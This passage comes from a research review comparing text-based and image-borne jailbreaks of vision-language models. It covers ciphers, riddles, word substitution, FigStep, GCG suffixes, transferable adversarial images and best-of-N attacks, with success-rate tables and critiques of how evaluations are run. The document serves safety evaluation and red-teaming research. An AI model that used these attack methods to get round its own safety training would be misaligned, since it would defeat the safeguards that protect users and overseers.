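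The gap for Haiku, the model with the clearest weakness to images, also depends heavily on the subject. For cybercrime, its rate rose from 6.1% with the textual cipher to 72.7% with the visual one, but for misinformation it was 33.3% with both.

The second trick used riddles. Each riddle hinted at a concept through a series of individually harmless analogies, and the model had to solve the riddles to find out what the request was about. With riddles, text worked better than images on all five models that received both versions. The success rates were 39.6% for text and 13.8% for images on Claude Haiku 4.5, 24.5% and 13.2% on GPT-5.2, and 67.9% and 52.2% on Gemini 3 Flash. On the two Qwen models, text led by 22 and 24 points. A request counted as broken if any combination of the candidate riddles worked, so these rates are not directly comparable with the cipher scores.

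The other two tricks replaced the forbidden item with something harmless and left the model to infer the original from context. If the forbidden item were plum jam, one image might show a boot simmering in a preserving pan, and another might show a cookbook with "boot" in its title in place of "plum jam". The text version used sentences in which a harmless word replaced the forbidden one.

Replacing the object worked better than the text version on three models and worse on three, while replacing the written word worked better on four and worse on two. The largest gap was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the text version succeeded 19.0% of the time, the replaced object 45.6% and the replaced word 48.6%. The two ciphers worked almost equally well on that model. These pairs are less closely matched than the ciphers, though, because a picture and a sentence don't give quite the same clues. For the replaced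 word, the paper's appendix also counts partial compliance as a success, whereas the main text requires full compliance.

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to requests conveyed visually. Haiku's cipher results support this well. The study as a whole gives less support to the stronger claim that images are generally easier to jailbreak models with than text, because which works better depends on the technique and the model.

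### Misunderstanding and refusal

A failed attack is evidence that a model's safety training is working only if it ended in a refusal, and the judges' labels show how many did. The figures below cover every response, so they differ from the best-of-five rates above. The last column is the rate of full compliance among responses that did not misunderstand the request. Partial compliance makes up the remainder of each row.

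| Model and attack | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied | Complied when it understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, textual cipher | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Haiku 4.5, visual cipher | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, textual cipher | 33.0% | 2.0% | 59.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, visual cipher | 20.3% | 12.8% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, textual riddle | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 35.3% |
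| Haiku 4.5, visual riddle | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, textual riddle | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, visual riddle | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 56.4% |

For the ciphers, the raw compliance rates understate the effect of the image. Qwen3-VL-32B complied about equally often with both versions, but it misunderstood the visual one more often. Among responses that showed understanding, its compliance rate was about 10 percentage points higher for the visual version. Counting only those responses also widens Haiku's gap, from about 10 points to 18.

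Qwen3-VL-235B complied much less often with visual riddles than with textual ones, but the difference disappears when misunderstood riddles are excluded. Azulay and colleagues argue that misunderstanding explains the riddle results in general, because the pictures are vaguer and the models fail to follow them. This does not fully explain the results for Haiku, which still complied about twice as often with textual riddles after the same adjustment.

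These adjusted rates are only a guide, because the requests that a model decodes may be simpler than the rest, and the judges found some responses hard to label. Of the judges' 624 disagreements, 35.4% were over whether the model had misunderstood the request or complied with it, perhaps because a fluent answer to a slightly wrong question can look like either.

A refusal does not prove that the model decoded the request, because it might refuse anything that looks like a secret message. The lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* describes Haiku as refusing the textual cipher 89% of the time, which is the share of requests on which the attack failed. Nearly all of Haiku's responses to that cipher were refusals, but counting every failed attack as a refusal would be badly wrong for the visual riddles. A control with harmless messages in the same cipher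 would help show whether a model is refusing the request or the cipher itself. If the model decodes and answers a harmless request, such as one for the time of day, its refusal of a harmful request is better evidence that it decoded that one too.

Azulay and colleagues warn that visual attacks may become more effective as models get better at visual reasoning. A model that currently misunderstands 70% of riddles might comply with more of them if it could solve them. But better decoding need not lead to more compliance. The visual cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% of requests to the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the stronger model was probably not worse at matching symbols to words.

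This problem would be most severe for QR codes. If a model cannot decode them from pixels, its attack success rate will be close to zero. That rate could change as soon as its developer adds a decoding tool, even if what the model is willing to answer stays the same.

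## Text jailbreaks carried over from language models

A typed jailbreak reaches the language backbone directly, as ordinary tokens. Some vision-language models, such as MiniGPT-4, were built by adding vision to a frozen backbone. Given only text, such a model computes exactly what the text-only model would from the same tokens. A text jailbreak therefore works equally often on both models, provided the chat format and settings are the same.

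Most developers retrain the backbone too, which makes the match approximate and can weaken refusals. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tracked Llama 2 Chat 7B as it learned to handle images. Attacks from text-only benchmarks succeeded more often as training went on, even though the training data was safe. The adapted model did about as well as the original on a test of ordinary helpfulness, so the damage was mostly to its refusals.

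### The main families

Text jailbreaks come in four broad families. Role-play templates are reusable prompts that give the model a character or situation in which refusing would seem out of place, and an attacker can insert any request into them. Persuasion rewrites the request as an appeal, using techniques people use on each other. Veiled or indirect wording avoids naming the forbidden thing or approaches it through its consequences. Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often gibberish, that a computer search selects to make a compliant answer more likely. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses an open model's internal gradients to decide which tokens to swap.

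JailBreakV-28K puts templates and suffixes in a single category because both leave the request itself unchanged. We therefore can't use the benchmark to compare templates written by people with suffixes found by a search.

### How Luo and colleagues built JailBreakV-28K

Luo and colleagues started with 2,000 forbidden requests covering 16 policy areas, from malware to unlicensed professional advice. About half were new, and the rest came from existing datasets. The researchers used these requests to attack eight text-only language models, including Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, Mixtral and Qwen1.5. The attacks used 78 templates already in circulation, 40 persuasion techniques, two kinds of indirect wording, and GCG. They produced 89,940 jailbreak prompts.

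Next, the researchers sent every prompt to all eight models. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier based on Llama 2 7B, to evaluate the answers, and kept the 5,000 prompts that jailbroke the most models. They paired each prompt with the four kinds of image (blank, noise, natural and generated), which gave 20,000 test cases.

The selection kept less than 6% of the prompts, so the benchmark measures how well proven jailbreaks carry over rather than how often a typical one works. Llama Guard also judged the final results. If it misclassifies certain harmless answers as harmful, the selection favoured prompts that produce such answers, and the same errors raised the final scores.

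The overall scores follow the template scores so closely that templates and suffixes must make up roughly nine in ten of the 5,000 prompts.

### What carried over

Luo and colleagues tested ten open vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, and reported an average attack success rate of 50.5% for the text-based transfer attacks. Their individual results actually average 56.5%, which also fits better with the 44% they give for the whole benchmark. (For 50.5% to be right, the image-borne cases would have to average about 28%, roughly twice what the published results show.)

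They also ran the 5,000 prompts on the backbones without images, and the average was 68.7%. That average counts each of the seven backbones once, although some appear in two of the ten models. The table below pairs each model with its backbone. The last column gives the average over the four kinds of image.

| Vision-language model | Backbone | Backbone alone | Full model, image attached |
|---|---|---|---|
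| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna 7B | 92.7% | 61.4% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | Vicuna 7B | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Vicuna 13B | 84.0% | 65.6% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | Vicuna 13B | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | Llama 7B | 80.5% | 68.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Zephyr 7B | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| InfiMM-Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2 7B | 59.7% | 50.5% |
| Bunny | Phi-2 | 50.6% | 47.6% |
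| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen 7B | 38.6% | 41.2% |

With this pairing, the backbones average 73.2% and the full models 56.5%. The pairing is imperfect because Qwen-VL-Chat uses the original Qwen 7B, while the researchers tested Qwen1.5, and the Llama versions may also differ.

Nearly all of the drop comes from the four models built on Vicuna, which fell by an average of 35 percentage points. The other six fell by about 4. This supports the idea that vision-language models inherit the weaknesses of their backbones, but the backbone isn't the only factor. LLaVA-1.5 7B and InstructBLIP 7B both use Vicuna 7B, yet the attacks worked about twice as often on LLaVA.

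InstructBLIP's low score probably does not reflect caution. About 68% of the prompts with indirect wording jailbroke the 7B model, but only 27% of the templates and suffixes did. Templates are often long and elaborate, so the model may have misunderstood the requests in them. Luo and colleagues did not count misunderstandings separately, so this is a guess.

The families also carried over unevenly. With backbones weighted by how many of the ten models use them, the averages were:

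| Family | Backbones alone | Full models, image attached |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and suffixes | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Persuasion | 66.9% | 34.1% |
| Veiled or indirect wording | 64.2% | 59.2% |

Persuasion lost about half its effect. The indirect wording lost very little, but judging by the scores, only about 1 or 2% of the prompts use it.

The kind of image hardly affected the success rate, which across all ten models was 54.3% with natural photographs, 56.8% with noise, 57.3% with blank images and 57.6% with generated ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the text determines whether the attack works. That is fair for templates, which dominate these averages, but persuasion was a little more sensitive to the image, averaging 29.2% with photographs and 36.6% with generated images.

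However, every case had some image attached, so the gap between the backbones and the full models combines the effects of the extra training and the image. The benchmark has no condition that separates the two.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

Luo and colleagues use "transfer" for a jailbreak that moves from a text-only language model to a vision-language model. Other papers use the word for an attack developed on one vision-language model and then used on another. It can also describe an attack that works on different requests, as when a single image gets a model to answer a typed request for plum jam and then one for chutney. Researchers usually call this property universality.

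An attack can have one of these properties without the others. Optimised images are the clearest example, because a single image can work for many requests but fail against every model except the one it was optimised against.

### Optimised images rarely work on other models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and evaluated more than 40 open models. They searched for images that would make a model answer forbidden typed requests, by adjusting the pixels to minimise

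$$L(\text{image}) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log p_m(y_n \mid q_n, \text{image}),$$

where $q_n$ is a forbidden request, $y_n$ is a harmful answer to it, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to that answer. A low value means that the image makes the harmful answers likely for every request and every model in the sum.

The search always succeeded against the model under attack, usually within 500 steps, and the resulting image also worked for requests that were not part of the search. The image had essentially no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or backbone with the attacked model, and regardless of whether the backbone had safety training. Each image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

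They found that images transferred partially, and only between near-identical models. Four models started from the same encoder, backbone and connector weights, but three were trained on extra data. An image optimised on the model without extra data raised the other three's harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was optimised on. (Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful the answers were, so these scores aren't attack success rates.) Images also worked to some extent on later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. They failed completely on a model whose connector had been trained separately before being trained together with the backbone.

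An attacker with access to eight models closely related to the target could get nearly full transfer, except against that separately trained model, but attackers rarely have such access. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable images despite serious effort, but they stress that they do not claim such images are impossible.

Attack images from that period also mostly failed in other tests. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), ten models refused an average of 98.75% of requests under an attack called Visual Adversarial Examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them.

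### Why text transfers more easily

One explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues concerns the size of the search space. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, has at most

$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104}$$

possible values. A colour image 512 pixels square has

$$256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}.$$

A search with that much freedom can easily find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or eight, but does not work in general.

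Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*: the models receive the same words but represent images differently. They illustrate this with two simple networks. The first computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ numbers representing the input $x$, and $w$ turns this list into an output. The second holds the same information, rotated by a matrix $Q$, and adjusts $w$ to compensate, so both networks give the same output for every input.

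Any change to the input then affects both networks equally. But suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $\delta$ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, and $Q$ is a random rotation, the effect on the second is as likely to help as to harm. Relative to the effect on the first network, its average size is about

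$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 numbers in the representation, as in Llama 2 7B, that is only 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to the backbone's representation, because each model's connector translates pixels in its own way. One of their experiments supports this analogy. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the backbone instead of the pixels, the attacks transferred between models, which suggests that the connector is what stops image attacks from transferring. The analogy still isn't obvious, since pixels are as much an input as words are, and optimised pixels do transfer between image classifiers. All the models they tested join separately built parts, so the argument may not apply to models that learned from text and images together from the start.

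They also tested text suffixes on 16 vision-language models, without images. They optimised each suffix against two models and tried it on the other 14, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that suffixes worked better on models with the same backbone as the two they were optimised against. Sharing the vision component made little or no difference. This is consistent with the weakness coming from the backbone, although success rates varied widely.

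Text attacks do not always transfer well, either. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimised suffixes and images on LLaVA 7B and MiniGPT-v2 7B, and found that both lost much of their effect on other models, even closely related ones. A suffix and an image together worked better than either alone. GCG finds suffixes by searching on particular models, so they may exploit those models' quirks, much as optimised images do. A role-play template relies on its meaning, which any competent language model will understand. That may be why the template-heavy prompts in JailBreakV-28K transferred so widely.

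Attacks that combine readable text with images can also transfer to other models. In *VERA-V* (2025), text-and-image prompts developed on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 66% on InternVL3 8B and 43% on GPT-4o.

### A later image that did transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with optimised images in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their method, UltraBreak, restricts the search to smooth patterns that still work when the image shifts or rotates, and it rewards answers for having the right meaning rather than for matching one exact wording. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL 7B and used it for every request on every other model.

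On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the average success rate on five other open models was 52.2%, compared with 6.0% without an attack. The effect on commercial models was smaller. The rate rose from 26.0% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28.0% to 42.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6.0% to 16.0% on Claude 3 Haiku. These commercial models are small or old, and the researchers left the most harmful requests out of these tests.

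The restrictions caused letter-like shapes to emerge in the image. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer between models because many vision-language models learn to read text. This fits the search-space explanation, since the restrictions ruled out many of the patterns that would have worked on only one model. It also suggests that optimised images transfer better when they contain something that different models recognise.

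### Text jailbreaks on newer models

UltraBreak also includes a text wrapper that steers the model towards a compliant, step-by-step answer. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues removed the image and sent only text, a rare measurement of a text-only attack on vision-language models. They used AdvBench and the seven SafeBench topics that are plainly about harm.

| Model | SafeBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
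| Qwen-VL-Chat | 51.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 92.1% | 91.2% |

Each generation of Qwen resisted the wrapper better than the one before. On GLM-4.1V, the wrapper seems to have lowered the success rate on SafeBench, which was 46.0% without any attack. An obvious attempt at manipulation may make some models more likely to refuse.

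By contrast, LLaVA-1.6's rate on AdvBench rose from 21.4% without an attack to 91.2% with the text alone, and adding the optimised image raised it only to 92.9%. Cui and colleagues attribute this weakness to poor safety training in the model's backbone, which fits the inherited weakness that Luo and colleagues described. The test used only one wrapper, though, so a model with a low rate could still be vulnerable to role-play or persuasion.

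Azulay and colleagues tested a textual cipher on stronger models. GPT-5.2 resisted it well, but it worked on most requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, so typed jailbreaks still succeeded on some capable vision-language models in 2026.

It is harder to say whether those models inherited the weakness. Google trains Gemini on text and images together, so it has no earlier text-only backbone for comparison. For Qwen3-VL, researchers could run the same typed prompts on the text-only Qwen3 models, much as Luo and colleagues did with the older backbones.

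## Which kind of attack works better, and why studies disagree

Studies that compare text jailbreaks with image-borne attacks disagree about which works better. When Gong and colleagues tested the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4, the image-borne attack FigStep succeeded on 82% of questions about illegal activities, 38% about hate speech and 86% about malware. The best of five text jailbreaks was DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fictional scenes and succeeded on 52%, 22% and 54%. GCG's optimised suffixes succeeded on 0%, 10% and 10%, despite a search that took 128,000 queries, and the other three text methods never exceeded 6%.

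Luo and colleagues found the reverse. In their tests on ten open models, text-based transfer attacks had an average success rate of 50.5%, while FigStep's rate ranged from 4.9% to 21.6%. Text also worked better in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where the attacker repeats the same request many times with small random variations. After 7,200 attempts per request on GPT-4o, the attack had succeeded on 87% of requests sent as text and 56% of those sent as images.

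These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date. But researchers still differ in how they choose prompts, judge answers and count attempts, and newer comparisons can disagree for the same reasons.

### One attack, two scores

Two teams attacked LLaVA-1.5 with FigStep and got very different success rates. Gong and colleagues report 84.0% on the 7B model and 88.2% on the 13B model, while Luo and colleagues report 8.35% and 15.5%. Since the attack and the models are the same, the gap must come from the judge, the number of attempts, the requests or the settings.

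Gong and colleagues tested FigStep on the 13B model with 50 questions, and its success rate was 92%. The rate fell by 10 points when they allowed one attempt instead of five, and by 20 points when they replaced the human judges with an AI judge. They did not combine the two changes, but if the losses add up, the rate would be about 62%. That is still more than 45 points above Luo's figure, so the two changes would account for less than half of the gap.

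Much of the rest may come from what each team counted as harm. Gong's reviewers counted unqualified legal, financial and health advice as a violation, and those subjects make up three of SafeBench's ten topics. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge and break down their results by policy. For the policy they label HC, evidently health consultation, the attack success rate is at most 6.7% on every model, while for malware it ranges from 41.3% to 73.5%. (Two of the ten rows in this breakdown are identical, apparently a copying error, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) A prompt that can get malware from a model can probably also get health advice, so Llama Guard most likely classified the advice as harmless. On SafeBench, a judge that never counted advice as a violation could lower FigStep's score by up to 30 points. This explanation is an inference, since neither team ran the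 other's judge on its own responses.

Model settings can also affect an attack's success rate. When Gong and colleagues raised MiniGPT-4's temperature from zero to one, making its answers more random, FigStep's rate rose from 58% to 90%.

### The image-borne half of JailBreakV-28K

Luo and colleagues tested FigStep alongside three kinds of query-relevant image, which makes 8,000 image-borne cases in total.

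| Model | Generated picture | Written phrase | Both | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.8% | 6.5% | 20.1% | 8.35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 5.8% | 5.7% | 19.2% | 15.5% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 8.0% | 20.3% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 11.2% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 7.1% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 7.1% | 18.8% | 24.7% | 10.1% |
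| InfiMM-Zephyr 7B | 8.4% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 4.9% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 1.25% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Bunny | 7.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% | 8.4% |
| Average | 6.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% | 11.6% |

The text attacks beat all four image-borne attacks on every model. The margin was smallest on InstructBLIP 7B, where text succeeded 29.1% of the time and the best image-borne attack 22.6%.

The ranking of the image-borne attacks also differs between the studies. Gong and colleagues found that FigStep worked much better than query-relevant images on MiniGPT-4, but in Luo's results the combined picture and phrase beat FigStep on nine of the ten models.

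### Prompts, questions and backbones

Stricter judging and fewer attempts help explain why FigStep scored so much lower in Luo's study. They explain less about why text attacks outscored it there, because each study used the same judge for text and image attacks. Gong and colleagues also allowed five attempts per question for FigStep and every text method except GCG, while Luo and colleagues scored each text-image pair once.

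The selection of prompts is a more likely reason. Luo and colleagues kept only about one in 18 of their text prompts, the ones that had worked best on text-only models, but ran FigStep at its default settings without a similar selection. This favored the text attacks. A real attacker might also choose the best prompts, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to the danger from proven text jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence that models resist text less than images.

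FigStep also succeeds more often with extra tries. When Gong and colleagues added ten rewordings of its typed instruction, its success rates on the three topics rose from 82% to 100%, from 38% to 76%, and from 86% to 98%.

The setup of the FigStep team's own comparison instead favored FigStep. The team chose three topics on which plain typed questions had never succeeded against MiniGPT-4, so the text jailbreaks had no easy questions. It also ran those jailbreaks with a public toolkit's default settings, whereas FigStep was its own method. Both teams disclose their choices, but neither measured how much those choices changed the scores, so the effect on the ranking is an inference.

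The backbones probably matter for the same reason. Llama 2 had learned to refuse many typed requests, whereas Vicuna, the backbone of four of Luo's ten models, complied with at least 84% of the selected prompts when tested on its own. Text attacks therefore had a much harder target in the first study than they did with most of the models in the second. But none of Luo's models uses Llama 2 Chat as its backbone, so the two studies cannot separate the effect of the backbone from that of the prompts.

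Other evidence shows more directly that the mix of requests affects the scores. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B gave harmful answers in 83% of cases about cyber abuse and 37% of cases about sexual content. Grammar also made a difference in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, where requests phrased as a consultation succeeded more often than statements or commands across several attacks.

### Judges with different rules

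Even accurate judges can disagree if they follow different rules. Balakrishnan and colleagues told their judge to count an answer as a success if it gave facts related to the harmful topic, partial information with a disclaimer, or real information inside a role-play. Azulay and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, counted only clear and usable answers. Suppose the forbidden request is for a plum jam recipe, and the model explains that jam needs fruit, sugar and heat, then warns the user not to try it. This is a successful jailbreak under the first rule but only partial compliance, which counts as a failure, under the second.

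*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* used a rule closer to the lenient one, counting an incomplete answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the request. The researchers checked by hand every response that their AI judge flagged as a jailbreak, which protects against false alarms but not against successes the judge missed.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tests automatic judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. In one set, agreement between annotators was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement. That is good, but some of an automatic judge's apparent mistakes will be on responses that people also disagree about.

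Changing the judge will usually raise or lower the measured success rates of both kinds of attack. It changes which kind scores higher only if it affects one more than the other, for instance because answers to pictured requests tend to be vaguer. In Gong's study, FigStep still scored higher than plain typed questions under an AI judge, but nobody tested the study's text jailbreaks with that judge.

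### What five attempts are worth

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing mismatched success rates is like comparing one medical treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. Both rates may be accurate, but they measure different things, as do a best-of-five success rate and a single-attempt rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) builds on this point and treats the number of attempts and how they are combined as a separate problem from the judge's accuracy.

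The formula for independent attempts might seem to offer a conversion. FigStep succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 33.0% of the time with a single attempt, in a 2026 test by Azulay and colleagues. If every attempt on every request had that chance, five attempts would give

$$1-(1-0.33)^5 \approx 0.87.$$

The measured rate was 45.9%. The two rates may not cover the same requests, because no whole number of successes out of the study's 159 requests gives 33.0%, while 33 out of 100 does. The generated pictures from MM-SafetyBench show the same pattern without this problem. On Qwen3-VL-235B, their success rate was 32.9% with one attempt and 48.7% with five, while the formula predicts about 86% for five.

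The formula fails because attempts on the same request tend to turn out alike. A model may answer one request nearly every time and refuse another nearly every time, and repetition adds little in either case. If request $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the expected best-of-k rate over $n$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],$$

which is never higher than the figure from putting the average probability into the simple formula. For example, suppose Haiku always answered 29% of the requests and had a 5% chance of answering each of the others. It would then answer about 33% of requests on a single attempt and 45% within five. Other mixtures would fit too, but all of them would need large differences between requests.

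The same pattern appears over thousands of attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the text attack on GPT-4o had broken half of the requests after 100 attempts. If the remaining requests had been just as easy, 700 attempts would have broken 99% of them. In fact, 7,200 attempts broke 87%. The researchers fitted the results with a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the channel. At high success rates the left side is roughly the share of requests still unbroken. That share keeps shrinking under a power law, but far more slowly than it would if all requests were equally hard.

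When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

Converting a single-attempt rate into a best-of-five rate requires knowing how the success probabilities vary across prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model at different temperatures. Except at the highest temperatures, the average single-attempt rate hardly changed, but the success probabilities of the individual prompts spread out considerably.

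Allowing more attempts can even change whether the image or text version of an attack works better. One of the attacks by Azulay and colleagues replaces a harmful word with a harmless one, either in an image or in sentences. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the text version had a success rate of 6.1% with one attempt, compared with 3.6% for the image version. With five attempts, the image version reached 12.9% and the text version 8.1%. These percentages represent small numbers of requests, but a study that reported only the one-attempt rates would reach the opposite conclusion from one that reported only the five-attempt rates.

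### Comparisons with fewer differences

Of the three studies at the start of this section, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* has the fairest comparison. The text and image attacks used the same 159 HarmBench requests and the same limit on attempts, and nobody preselected prompts for either. Text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on every model tested with both. At 7,200 attempts, the image attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Claude 3 Opus, 67% to GPT-4o mini, 56% to GPT-4o, 46% to Gemini 1.5 Flash, 33% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25% to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

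The two versions still differed in more than the channel. The text attack distorted the spelling of the request, while the image attack kept the words intact and varied how they looked. The typed requests also came with no image. The researchers sent images to the two GPT-4o models at low fidelity, which may have made some requests hard to read.

That last difference may have a surprisingly large effect on the results. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to every request and left the typed words unchanged. On harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 points. It also made some models refuse more harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% without an image and 63% with one, though three open models showed no such increase. If a model is more cautious whenever it receives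 an image, an image-borne attack has a disadvantage unrelated to its content.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a blank image raised the average success rate slightly. They put their requests inside jailbreak framings, such as a story or an academic analysis, and tested mostly different models, so both findings may be right. Luo's comparison avoids the problem because every text jailbreak in it came with an image.

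Wang and colleagues also provide the largest matched comparison. They sent 16 models 8,160 jailbreaks each with the instruction typed, and the same number with the instruction written in an image. The typed version succeeded 50.70% of the time and the image version 40.59%. Misreading explains little of the gap. The models misunderstood 0.37% of the typed instructions and 4.14% of those in images, and without those cases the success rates were 50.89% for text and 42.34% for images.

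The gap between the two channels varied widely by model. It was 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 on Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 on Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.8 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Wang and colleagues give the size of each gap but not its direction. All 16 gaps add up to 212.5 points, while the average lead for text implies a net total of about 162, so the gaps in favour of images must add up to about 25 points. Each of the three largest gaps exceeds that total, so text must have been well ahead on those three models. Images were ahead on at least one of the others.

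The choice of jailbreak framing affected success more than the choice between text and images. The success rates of the best and worst of Wang's six framings differed by over 40 points, about four times the average gap between text and images. A study could therefore make either channel look more vulnerable by giving it the better framing.

Not every comparison of this type favours text. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that typographic images weakened models' refusals more than equivalent typed prompts did, even though the models understood the images less well. The results might differ because *Text2VLM*'s prompts split the harmful content between text and image, while Wang's pictured instructions put all of it in an image, or because the studies tested different models.

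### The 2023 image attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues reran FigStep and the three kinds of query-relevant image on six newer models, using HarmBench requests and the strict three-judge vote they used for their own attacks. Each cell gives the success rate for a single attempt, then for the best of five.

| Model | FigStep | Written phrase | Generated picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
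| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% / 45.9% | 5.0% / 5.0% | 6.3% / 6.3% | 11.5% / 11.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% / 3.8% | 3.8% / 5.7% | 6.3% / 10.8% | 3.4% / 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% / 10.1% | 4.4% / 5.0% | 7.6% / 7.6% | 6.8% / 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% / 10.1% | 11.9% / 11.9% | 22.2% / 22.2% | 20.3% / 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0% / 49.1% | 24.5% / 33.3% | 32.9% / 48.7% | 29.1% / 44.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% / 11.3% | 32.7% / 37.7% | 41.1% / 56.3% | 45.3% / 60.8% |

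In several cells the two rates are identical. Either four more attempts produced no further successes, or those cells contain only one response per request. The second explanation seems more likely for Gemini 3 Flash, which complied with many more requests when other attacks were repeated.

FigStep still works on some models. It did better on Claude Haiku 4.5 than any of the newer attacks in the study, whether text-based or image-borne, but it barely worked on GPT-5.2. An earlier test with different requests found a similar contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the difference between the two model families is unlikely to be specific to HarmBench.

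The ranking of the image-borne attacks changes from model to model. FigStep succeeded far more often than the query-relevant images on Haiku and far less often on Qwen3-VL-32B. Even within the Qwen family, FigStep succeeded on 49.1% of requests to the larger of the two models and 11.3% of requests to the smaller.

Since 2023, however, pictures seem to have become more effective than writing in images. In the original MM-SafetyBench tests, a typographic image of a key phrase was much more effective on LLaVA-1.5 than a generated picture, although Luo and colleagues found the two about equal on that model. On all six newer models, the picture was at least slightly more effective. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Ten models refused a neutral question paired with a harmful image 61% to 100% of the time if the image contained harmful writing, but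 10% to 93% of the time if it was a natural picture. Typographic images may now be among the easier image-borne attacks to recognise.

### Which ranking holds for which model

On MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, FigStep beat five text jailbreaks at their default settings. On the ten open models Luo tested, text jailbreaks already known to work beat FigStep and query-relevant images. These older results don't contradict each other, and neither establishes whether models are generally more vulnerable to image or text attacks.

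For GPT-4o, the evidence for text is stronger. Text attacks worked better in both *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and Balakrishnan's test with matched prompts, even though the two used different judges and very different numbers of attempts. For more recent models, Wang's results show that a whole instruction usually works at least as well typed as written in an image, and much better typed on a few models.

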